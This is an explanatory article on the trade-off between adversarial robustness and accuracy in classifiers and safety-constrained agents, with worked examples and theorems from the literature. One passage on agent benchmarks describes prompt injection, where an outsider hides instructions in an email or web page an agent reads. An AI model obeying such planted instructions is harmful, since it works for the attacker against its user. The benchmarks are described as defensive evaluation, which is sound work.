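# Is there an unavoidable trade-off between robust constraint satisfaction and agent capability?

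## What do robustness, accuracy, safety constraint and capability mean?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep behaving correctly when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Much of the research concerns image recognition. Neural networks that label ordinary photographs well often mislabel the same photographs after changes too slight for a person to notice. Training methods that reduce this weakness usually also lower accuracy on unchanged photographs. A similar problem arises for agents, systems that take a series of actions, such as robots or programs built on language models. An agent may have to respect a safety limit even when its sensors give false readings, and the caution this requires may make it worse at its task. Some proofs suggest that such losses are unavoidable and others that they are avoidable, largely because theorists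 make different assumptions about the data, the adversary and the kinds of system allowed.

### Classifiers

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a classifier labels photographs "night" or "day" by average brightness alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Five night photographs have brightness 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.48, and five day photographs have 0.52, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. If the classifier labels photographs "day" when their brightness is above 0.50, it gets all ten right. Its standard accuracy (also called clean accuracy), the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly, is 100%.

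Suppose an adversary can shift the brightness of any photograph by up to 0.05, a limit called the perturbation budget and written ε. The adversary can raise the night photograph at 0.48 to 0.53 and lower the day photograph at 0.52 to 0.47, and the rule then gets both wrong. It classifies the other eight correctly under every allowed shift, so its robust accuracy is 80%. If the threshold is 0.60 instead, the rule mislabels the day photograph at 0.52 even without a shift, but it classifies the other nine correctly under every allowed shift. Its accuracy and robust accuracy are then both 90%. A more complicated rule would not help, because the adversary can turn 0.48 into 0.52. Any rule that labels every shifted version of the night photograph correctly must therefore mislabel the day photograph.

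Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, define robust accuracy as a probability:

Pr[ g(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x ]

Here g is the classifier, x an input drawn at random and y its true class. They call this quantity "astuteness", and they call a classifier "robust" at x if its answer stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of x, whether or not that answer is right. A rule that always answers "day" is robust everywhere in this sense, but wrong on half the photographs. Robust accuracy requires an answer that is both constant and correct. Since x is one of the allowed x′, a classifier's robust accuracy can never exceed its standard accuracy.

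A gap between those two figures for one classifier is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. To test for one, we need to compare the standard accuracy of a robust classifier with that of a classifier built without regard to any adversary. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) points out that papers on robustness rarely report the non-robust classifier's accuracy, and proposes an accuracy gap, which is the standard accuracy of the robust model minus that of an ordinary reference model. For the two brightness rules, the gap is 90 − 100 = −10 percentage points.

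The distance in the definition is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. On the larger ImageNet collection, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ adversary can change every value by up to 8 steps on the original scale. The ℓ2 adversary can change every value by just over 2 steps if it spreads its budget evenly, or it can make larger changes to a few pixels. These budgets are conventions, and other kinds of perturbation are possible. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note that other researchers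 have studied rotations and smooth distortions, and that the right set of perturbations depends on the application.

Nobody can try every perturbation of a real image, so researchers report accuracy under the attacks they ran. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attack methods. Adding a fifth could lower the measured accuracy but never raise it, so any robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true value.

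The main method for building robust classifiers is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, δ for the perturbation, E for the average over the data, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximisation, the adversary finds the most damaging change to a given input, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, the trainer starts from a point near the image, takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss, and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The trainer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss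 on the altered image and repeats this with the next batch.

If the true inner maximum is low, no allowed attack can succeed, but a step-by-step search may stop at a lower local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that searches of this type come close to the highest loss they can find, though it cannot exclude rare, isolated perturbations that do more damage.

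Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training. If the loss counts errors and the trainer can choose any classifier, the solution is the Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible standard accuracy on the given distribution. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study the trade-off by comparing this classifier with the solution of the min-max problem.

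### Agents under a safety constraint

An agent's actions change the situations it meets later, so its errors can build on one another. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from its observation. The expected reward of a policy is

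R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost at each step for unsafe behaviour. Its expected total, C(π), has the same form. The agent must find the policy with the highest R(π) among those with C(π) ≤ κ, where κ is a fixed threshold. The constraint applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed κ in some individual runs.

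Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained simulated robots under such constraints. In one task, a car, a drone or a four-legged walker earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost for breaking a speed limit or leaving its track. In a simplified version that shows the problem, the car's reward is its speed, its top speed is 15 metres per second, the limit is 10 and the permitted cost is zero. The car can only accelerate or brake, and its only measure of speed is a speedometer. It would travel at 15 without the limit, but with the limit and an accurate speedometer it travels at 10.

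An observational adversary, ν, changes what the agent observes but not the true state. When the state is s, the agent sees ν(s), a state within ε of s, and acts on that, but the world still evolves from s. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised this set-up and illustrated it with a car that steers into a wall because its GPS position is slightly wrong. The adversary can represent an attacker or the worst case of ordinary sensor error. A separate branch of robust reinforcement learning deals with changes to the world itself, such as a heavier load or different friction.

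Suppose the speedometer may be wrong by 0.5 in either direction. A car that holds the needle at 10 may be travelling at 10.5. To stay within the limit of 10 whatever the error, it must hold the needle at 9.5. It then travels at 9.5 when the speedometer is accurate, and at only 9 when the speedometer reads 0.5 too high.

Robust constraint satisfaction means that C(π, ν), the expected cost of policy π when ν corrupts its observations, stays at or below κ for every ν within the budget. The policy must satisfy the constraint and also be insensitive to corrupted observations, and it can do either without the other. The car that holds the needle at 10 obeys the limit as long as the speedometer is accurate. A car with its throttle jammed open is unaffected by false readings but always breaks the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore maximise reward subject to a cost condition that must hold for all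 adversaries. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) likewise replaces the expected cost in the ordinary constraint with the highest expected cost that corrupted observations can cause, and also considers perturbations that build up over time.

The adversary here can affect both reward and cost, and the two can rise or fall together. If a car's speedometer reads too high, the car slows down, which lowers its reward but keeps it within the speed limit. The car speeds up if the reading is too low, earning more reward while breaking the limit. Protecting an agent's reward from corrupted observations is therefore a different task from keeping the agent within its safety limit.

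### Why robustness cannot raise the optimum

Consider three sets of policies: all policies, those that satisfy the constraint when observations are accurate, and those that satisfy it under every adversary in the budget. An adversary that changes nothing is always within the budget. A policy in the third set therefore belongs to the second as well, and the best member of a smaller set cannot beat the best member of a larger set that contains it. Hence:

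best unconstrained reward ≥ best constrained reward ≥ best robustly constrained reward

All three terms are values of R(π), the reward on unattacked episodes. Using the reward under the worst adversary for the third term could lower it further but not raise it. For the car, the chain is 15 ≥ 10 ≥ 9.5.

The first difference is how much the constraint reduces performance, which is 5 metres per second for the car. The second is how much robustness reduces it, which is 0.5 here, or 1 if the car's score is its speed under the worst false reading. The same reasoning applies to classifiers. Requiring robust accuracy shrinks the set of allowed classifiers, and the Bayes classifier is the best of the unrestricted set. In the brightness example, the reduction is 10 percentage points.

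Robustness can therefore never raise the optimum. The open questions are when the second inequality is strict and how large the difference is. The two sides are equal whenever some policy that is best under the ordinary constraint already keeps to the limit under every allowed corruption. For example, the robust constraint doesn't lower the best speed of a car that can only reach 9 metres per second. In other cases, there may be no policy that satisfies the robust constraint. If the road also had a minimum speed of 9.8, a car with a speedometer error of 0.5 could not guarantee staying between 9.8 and 10.

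The chain compares the best possible policies for one task and one set of candidates. Trained systems often fall short of the best, so robust training can improve their ordinary performance. When Tsipras and colleagues trained image classifiers on few examples, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As they added data, the benefit shrank, and eventually the robust models became less accurate than the ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues report that, with no adversary present, their robust agents earned noticeably more reward than ordinary agents in several environments. Both findings are consistent with the inequalities, because the ordinary training had not reached its own optimum and the pressure towards stable answers happened to bring the system closer to it.

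### How researchers measure capability

For classifiers, capability means standard accuracy. For agents in simulated control tasks, it means reward on unattacked episodes, which Liu and colleagues list as "natural" performance. Reward under attack is a less suitable measure of capability because it depends on both how good the agent is at its task and how well it resists interference.

Language-model agents have no single reward, so researchers count completed tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test with 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software, such as finding a day's appointments in a calendar. Code checks the agent's answer and the resulting state of the software. Benign utility is the share of these tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Separate figures measure how the agent performs under prompt injection,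 in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary ideal model to define what it would mean for such an agent to be robust without losing capability. Given text that contains an injection, this model responds exactly as it would with the injection removed. Given clean text, it responds exactly as the undefended model does. The adversary's budget here limits where an attacker can write, rather than using a norm to limit what they write. They can write in untrusted material but never in the user's own instructions, and one test allows them 800 attempts per task.

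Their ideal uses the undefended model as the standard of capability, much as Bunzel uses an ordinary classifier. Neither standard is the true optimum. Even if a defended model matches its undefended original, a better agent without the defence may still be possible.

### Existence, learning and practice

The claim that robustness and capability conflict can mean three things. The strongest version is that no system can achieve both for a given task and budget. A weaker version is that such a system exists, but finding it takes too much data, too much computation or too large a model. The weakest is that current methods fail to find such a system, but better methods could.

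This division follows *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018), which lists four mutually exclusive explanations for why classifiers are vulnerable. Either no robust classifier exists, or identifying one requires too much training data, or the data suffice but the computation is intractable, or researchers "just have not found the right algorithm yet". The second and third concern learning. Model size belongs with them because *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks on which simple classifiers can be accurate but not robust, while more complex ones can be robust.

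A proof that covers every possible classifier can establish the first claim, and Tsipras and colleagues give one for an artificial distribution of data. A single system that meets both goals refutes that claim for the task in question. Yang and colleagues argue that such a system is possible for the standard image datasets because their classes are far enough apart (a property called r-separation), and they attribute the observed losses to current methods. A measured loss of accuracy or reward cannot distinguish between the three claims, because we would expect one under any of them.

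Bubeck and colleagues cite human vision as evidence that a robust classifier can exist, since people seem to recognise objects with few errors and small perturbations do not fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. If that is right, human vision shows that a classifier can be robust and fairly accurate, but it does not show whether a robust classifier can be as accurate as the best networks.

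## When must a robust classifier be less accurate?

If a conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data distribution, more training examples and bigger models cannot remove it. The best-known proof that such a conflict can exist uses a simple artificial task.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues consider two equally likely classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d + 1 numerical features. The first feature, x₁, is either +1 or −1, and it equals the label with probability p (0.95 in their example). The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small and positive.

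Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time, because the noise is far larger than the difference between the classes. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03y but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature alone.

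Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 (an ℓ∞ budget). The adversary subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature when the label is +1 and adds 0.06 when it is −1. The average of the weak features then has mean −0.03y, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the averaging rule is right only 0.13% of the time. Each change is small compared with the noise in that feature, but the noise mostly cancels in the average and the changes don't, because they all have the same sign. A shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of the first feature, which is +1 or −1, so a rule that uses only the sign of x₁ has standard and robust accuracy of 95%.

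A cleverer rule might be expected to combine the two kinds of feature and keep most of both advantages. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this is impossible. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

against an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η or more. For p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 1% standard error therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 4% standard error at most 76%. At 5% standard error the limit is 95%, which the rule based on x₁ attains. As standard accuracy approaches 100%, robust accuracy falls to zero.

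The proof depends on the fact that the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. Without an attack, x₁ points to one class and the weak features come from the other in 5% of examples, and the weak features are right. Under attack, the same mismatch occurs in 95% of examples, and x₁ is right. The mismatched inputs look the same in both situations, so a classifier has to treat them the same way. Suppose it sides with the weak features on a share q of them, and answers correctly whenever the two sources agree on unaltered data. Then

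standard accuracy = 0.95 + 0.05q

accuracy under attack = 0.95(1 − q)

A standard accuracy of 99% requires q = 0.8, which leaves an accuracy of 19% under attack. Answering against both sources when they agree would raise robust accuracy, since both are sometimes wrong under attack, but it would lower standard accuracy by 19 times as much.

The theorem holds for "any classifier", not only for linear ones like the averaging rule. Its proof puts no restriction on the function, so it also covers deep networks and the Bayes classifier. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) describes it as holding for "every model". It also calls the factor p/(1 − p) an absolute constant, although the factor grows without limit as p approaches 1. The paper that proves this theorem has a second one that is limited to support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier. With unlimited data, ordinary training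 gives these machines a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives them an accuracy of p on both measures.

The conflict depends on the distribution and the adversary's budget. If x₁ always matched the label, a rule based on it would have perfect standard and robust accuracy. An adversary with a budget far below η could not reverse the average. The theorem shows that a conflict can exist for every classifier, but not how closely real data resemble this example.

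### Predictive features that are not robust

Tsipras and colleagues call the weak features "non-robust". They are useful on unaltered data, but the adversary can make them indicate the wrong class. To look for similar features in real images, the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from handwritten 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only slightly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the adversary's budget. The researchers then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels and gradually added the rest. Beyond a certain point, each addition raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. The theory predicts this, but a linear classifier can only weigh pixels one by one, and a network might learn robust patterns across several pixels.

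An adversary can also lower the best possible robust accuracy without forcing a trade-off with standard accuracy. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, analyse a single feature that has a normal distribution with the same variance in both classes. If the two means are −2 and +2 and the standard deviation is 1, the most accurate rule puts its threshold at zero and is right 97.7% of the time. Against an adversary with a budget of 0.5, its robust accuracy is 93.3%. No other rule does better, so robustness requires no loss of standard accuracy. The best robust rule changes abruptly when the budget exceeds 2, half the distance between the means. The adversary can then more than cancel the difference between the classes, so the best robust rule is to give the same answer every time, which is right for half the inputs.

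A conflict therefore arises when the best rule changes with the budget. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, show when this happens for normally distributed data with many features. The two classes have means +μ and −μ, where μ is now a list of numbers, one for each feature. The adversary cancels as much of μ as the budget allows, and the best robust rule uses what is left. If the features are independent with variance 1 and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each component of μ shrinks toward zero by ε, and those smaller than ε in magnitude become zero.

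For example, suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and 400 others have a mean of 0.1. The most accurate rule uses all of them and has a standard accuracy of 99.8%, but its robust accuracy against a budget of 0.1 is 91.0%. The best robust rule ignores the 400 small features. Its robust accuracy is 97.1% and its standard accuracy is 97.7%, about 2 percentage points below that of the most accurate rule. The corresponding gap in the example of Tsipras and colleagues is about 5 points.

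### Unequal noise and a theorem about transformers

The same kind of conflict can occur with an ℓ2 budget. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves this for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network receives labelled examples of a new task and uses them to classify another input, without any change to its parameters. In every task, the two classes are normally distributed with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how noisy each direction is. The tasks differ only in a random rotation of the data.

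Kumano considers a sufficiently deep network that has been adversarially trained on infinitely many tasks and is then given infinitely many examples of a new one. This network reaches the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve. Even with unlimited data, however, its standard error exceeds the Bayes classifier's by a fixed positive amount, unless ε = 0 or a quantity called r equals 1.

To see what r is, choose coordinates in which the features are independent, and let λᵢ be the variance of feature i. The most accurate rule is a weighted sum in which feature i has weight μᵢ/λᵢ, so precise features count for more. The best robust rule uses the weight

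μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the budget. The number r counts the different variances among the features that distinguish the classes. (Formally, it is the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ along which μ has a component.) If all these features are equally noisy, r is 1. Adding τ then shrinks every weight by the same factor, which leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. If r is 2 or more, the precise features lose a larger share of their weight than the noisy ones, and the rule moves away from the most accurate one.

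The effect can be large even with two features. Let the first have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the second a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. The second predicts the label better, because its standard deviation is only 0.2, but an adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 1.11 can easily reverse it. The most accurate rule gives the second feature over six times the weight of the first, and has a standard accuracy of 99.9% and a robust accuracy of 12%. The best robust rule gives the second feature about half the weight of the first, which lowers standard accuracy to 98.7% but raises robust accuracy to 84%.

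The exemption for r = 1 holds only for ℓ2 budgets. In the earlier example with 401 features, all the variances are equal, so an ℓ2 adversary would create no conflict, but the ℓ∞ adversary did. Bhagoji and colleagues trace the conflict to a mismatch between the norm that limits the adversary and the shape of the noise. When the two match, the same rule is best at every budget that leaves some difference between the classes.

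Kumano also trained full transformers on two-class problems built from photographs. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%, a loss no bigger than the typical variation between runs. On Tiny ImageNet, standard accuracy fell further, from 77.4% to 67.0%. Photographs are not normally distributed and the training was finite, so the theorem may or may not explain these losses.

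### When the output is a number

A system that predicts a quantity rather than a class can face the same problem. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derives a bound that needs few assumptions about the data. Let R(f) be half the mean squared error of a predictor f on unaltered inputs, and let R_ε(f) be the same quantity under the worst allowed perturbation. Then

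R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ L_ε(f)/6

where L_ε(f) measures how sharply f responds to small changes. To compute it, take the largest change in the prediction that an allowed perturbation can cause, square it, and average over the inputs. The bound holds because the adversary changes the input but not the true value. If the prediction moves a long way, it cannot have been close to the true value both before and after. So if every accurate predictor for a task is sharp, no accurate predictor is robust.

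Bahmani applies this to ridge functions, which depend on the input only through a single weighted sum. In this case, the function raises the sum to a fixed power k, and the data are its values plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The simplest case is k = 1, which is linear regression. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the budget is in ℓ2, no linear predictor can be both accurate and robust once ε is much larger than

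σ/‖θ‖₂

where θ is the list of true weights and ‖θ‖₂ its Euclidean length. A perturbation of size ε can move the prediction by ε‖θ‖₂, so at this threshold the adversary can do about as much damage as the noise. If the weights have length 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0.1, and a budget of 0.5 lets the adversary move the prediction by 5. The result does not apply when the noise drowns the signal. A predictor that hardly responds to its input is then robust and loses little accuracy. The threshold is also only correct up to a constant factor, so it shows where robustness becomes impossible but does not give an exact price.

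Bahmani states that, for ℓ∞ budgets, the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of inputs d grows. This is right when the weights are spread evenly, because the adversary can then add up many small effects, but it is not right in general. If all the weight is on one input, changes to the others have no effect, and the threshold does not depend on d. The error comes from a supremum that Bahmani gives as 1/d but that equals 1, the value when only one weight is non-zero.

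More exact results exist for linear regression. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, compute the whole curve of achievable combinations of standard and adversarial error for normally distributed inputs. *Robust Linear Regression* finds that, for each attack strength, greater accuracy requires giving up robustness only once standard error is below a certain level.

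### The best robust accuracy a distribution allows

The results so far concern particular families of distributions, but Bhagoji and colleagues, and Pydi and Jog, also prove a formula for the highest possible robust accuracy on any distribution with two equally common classes. The formula is based on the fact that if two examples of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, the adversary can move both to the point halfway between them, where no classifier can label both correctly.

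The next step is to pair the examples of one class with those of the other so that as many pairs as possible lie within 2ε. This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here a move costs nothing if it covers a distance of at most 2ε, and 1 if it is longer. Let D be the lowest possible average cost, which is the share of examples that must have a distant partner. Then

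lowest possible robust error = ½(1 − D)

In the night and day example, ε was 0.05, so two photographs conflict if their brightness differs by at most 0.10. Only the pair at 0.48 and 0.52 is that close. The other four of the five pairs are distant, so D is 0.8 and the lowest robust error is 10%, which the threshold at 0.60 achieves. If ε rises to 0.12, two separate pairs conflict (0.48 with 0.70, and 0.35 with 0.52), and the lowest robust error is 20%. The formula gives the exact optimum rather than only a bound because of a classical theorem about matchings. For a finite set of examples, the theorem shows that the largest number of separate conflicting pairs equals the smallest number of examples a classifier must give up.

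The formula agrees with the result of Tsipras and colleagues. In their setup, 10% of each class can be paired with examples from the other class that have the same x₁ and weak features exactly 2η away. The lowest robust error is therefore 5%, which is the error of the rule that uses only x₁. The pairing also shows that a budget of η is enough to make the weak features useless, since the adversary can move both classes to the same midpoint. With the theorem's budget of 2η, the adversary can make the weak features indicate the wrong class.

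The formula does not measure how much standard accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust, because the best robust rule may also be the most accurate one, as in Pydi and Jog's example with a single feature. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the same theory to derive further limits on robust accuracy from the geometry of the classes in high dimensions.

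Because the formula needs only distances, researchers can apply it to real images. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, measured the distance from each image in one class to each image in the other, and computed the best pairing. With ℓ∞ budgets, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were not very informative. With ℓ2 budgets, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the bound required, and the gap widened as the budget grew. The gap was especially wide on CIFAR-10, where training failed to converge above a budget of 1.5. Those extra errors come from the training method or the network, since some rule could have avoided them on the same images.

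Pydi and Jog also found no forced errors between two CIFAR-10 classes at ℓ∞ budgets as high as 40/255, five times the usual 8/255. They argue that a sample can make classes look further apart than they really are, so they also added normally distributed noise around each image. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, the lowest possible error then rose from zero to 25%. But the standard deviation of this noise was half the average distance between images of the two classes. By their formula, noise that strong causes about 16% error for two images at the average distance, even without an adversary. The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence about clean photographs.

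Their concern about samples is still justified, as the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows. Suppose we draw 2,000 examples of each class with 10,000 weak features. Because the noise in each feature is independent, any two examples will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the adversary needs them to be within 0.12 in every feature. The pairing method would find no conflicts and give a lowest robust error of zero, although the true figure is 5%. The main reply to these theorems relies on evidence that the images in a dataset are far apart. That evidence shows that some rule can classify those images robustly, but not that the rule would also work on new ones.

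## Does the conflict disappear when the classes are well separated?

In the conflicts described so far, the classes overlap or the adversary can make them overlap. If the classes are too far apart for the adversary to make them overlap, a single classifier can have both perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove this and argue that the standard image datasets meet the condition.

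### A classifier based on distances

Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if examples from different classes are always at least 2r apart. This must hold for every example the distribution can produce (the support of each class), not just those in a dataset. If the ten night and day photographs were the only possible ones, the closest pair from different classes would be at 0.48 and 0.52, so r would be 0.02.

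Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. Let dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible member of class i. The classifier computes a score for each class,

fᵢ(x) = dᵢ(x)/r

and chooses the class with the lowest score.

Suppose x belongs to class y. Its score for y is 0, and its score for every other class is at least 2, because the other classes are at least 2r away. If an adversary moves x by less than r, its distance to each class changes by less than r, so each score changes by less than 1. The score for y is then still below 1 and the others are still above 1, so the classifier still answers y. This is true of every possible x, so standard and robust accuracy are both 100%. (Yang and colleagues also include perturbations of exactly r. That is slightly too strong, because if two examples are exactly 2r apart, the adversary can move both to the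 midpoint.)

In the earlier example, the adversary could shift brightness by 0.05, well above the r of 0.02, so the proof did not apply. An adversary limited to a shift of 0.01 can raise the night photograph from 0.48 to 0.49. The photograph is then 0.01 from the nearest night photograph and 0.03 from the nearest day photograph, and the classifier still labels it correctly.

The proof works because the scores change slowly near the data. A function f is L-locally Lipschitz at radius r if

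|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′)

for every class i and every x′ within r of x. The distance scores satisfy this with L = 1/r. A neural network also computes a score for each class, and it can classify every original image correctly even if its scores change steeply nearby. To be robust as well, it needs scores that differ clearly between classes and change little within the adversary's budget.

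### How far apart real images are

For each image in four datasets, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes). The table gives the smallest of these distances. The last column is r (half the smaller distance) divided by the usual budget.

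| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | r/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The proof requires half the distance between images to exceed ε, whereas Yang and colleagues compare ε with the full distance when they describe the separation as three to seven times the usual budget. All four datasets still meet the proof's condition, although SVHN does so by a much smaller margin than the others. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, measured CIFAR-10 separately, with training and test images together, and also found a smallest distance of 0.212. This is 54 of the 255 steps on the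 colour scale. Half of that, r, is 27 steps, compared with a usual budget of 8.

The figures leave out a few training images. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images in SVHN: two copies of the same photograph, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and a very noisy image. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed three photographs that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy images. These removals make little difference to the argument, because any classifier must get one copy of each duplicated photograph wrong even without an adversary, and a handful of errors changes accuracy on these training sets by less than 0.01 percentage points.

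A more important qualification is that ℓ∞ separation is easy to achieve. Two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by that much, even if the rest are identical. Siedel and colleagues therefore expect large ℓ∞ distances between images.

### From separated samples to separated classes

Yang and colleagues also repeated their measurements with random labels, to show that images of different classes are further apart than images in general. The smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10, but both of the lower figures are still more than twice the usual budget. The distance-based classifier would therefore be perfectly accurate and robust on these training images even with meaningless labels, which no classifier could predict for new images. Separation within a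 sample is thus weak evidence that a robust classifier can also be accurate on images outside it.

The distances from test images to training images are better evidence, because the test images are new. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.220 of a training image from another class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They argue that even if the classes come close together somewhere, such images must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. However, this shows only that test images are rarely close to these particular training images from other classes. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the examples in a sample would almost certainly be far apart too, even though the conflict exists there.

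How people label images gives a stronger reason to believe that the classes are separate. If a person would still call one photograph a dog and another a cat after any change of 8 colour steps to either, the adversary cannot make the two photographs identical. This argument fails for pictures that are already ambiguous. Yang and colleagues accept that some dogs may look like cats, but say that standard datasets mostly exclude such images.

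The proof uses distances to every possible member of each class, which nobody knows even if the classes are separate. With only a sample, the obvious substitute is to copy the label of the nearest training image. Yang and colleagues point out that this classifier matches the one in the proof only with unlimited data or when every possible member of each class is known. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.475 with random ones. The random-label figure is barely smaller, even though it includes most images of the test image's own class and the true-label figure excludes them all. A typical image is therefore not much closer to its own class than to the others, so the nearest training image by this distance is a poor guide to the class.

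Yang and colleagues trained some neural networks of ordinary size with access to the test images and their labels, to show that such networks can represent a function that is both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, they reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy under the attack used, and both figures were at least 99.9% on MNIST and SVHN. Because training used the test data, these scores are not evidence about performance on new images. They do show that network size and design do not prevent robustness on those particular images.

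### Whether one continuous function is enough

In *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) agree that overlapping classes do not explain the losses seen in practice, but doubt that a neural network can represent the ideal classifier. Most networks produce continuous scores, which never jump as the input changes gradually. Barati and colleagues argue that each of several regions may have a good continuous classifier even though no single continuous classifier works in all of them.

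Their theorem concerns decision boundaries that, within each region, are the points where some holomorphic function (a differentiable function of complex variables) equals zero. On a suitable domain, a continuous classifier with such a boundary exists if and only if a single holomorphic function on the whole domain is zero exactly on that boundary. If the domain has holes, there may be no such function.

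This does not undermine the proof for separated classes. Barati and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues as joining local classifiers by averaging, but the distances dᵢ(x) are defined for every input and continuous everywhere, so no joining is needed. The theorem also fixes the boundary in advance, whereas a classifier for separated classes can put its boundary anywhere in the gap between them.

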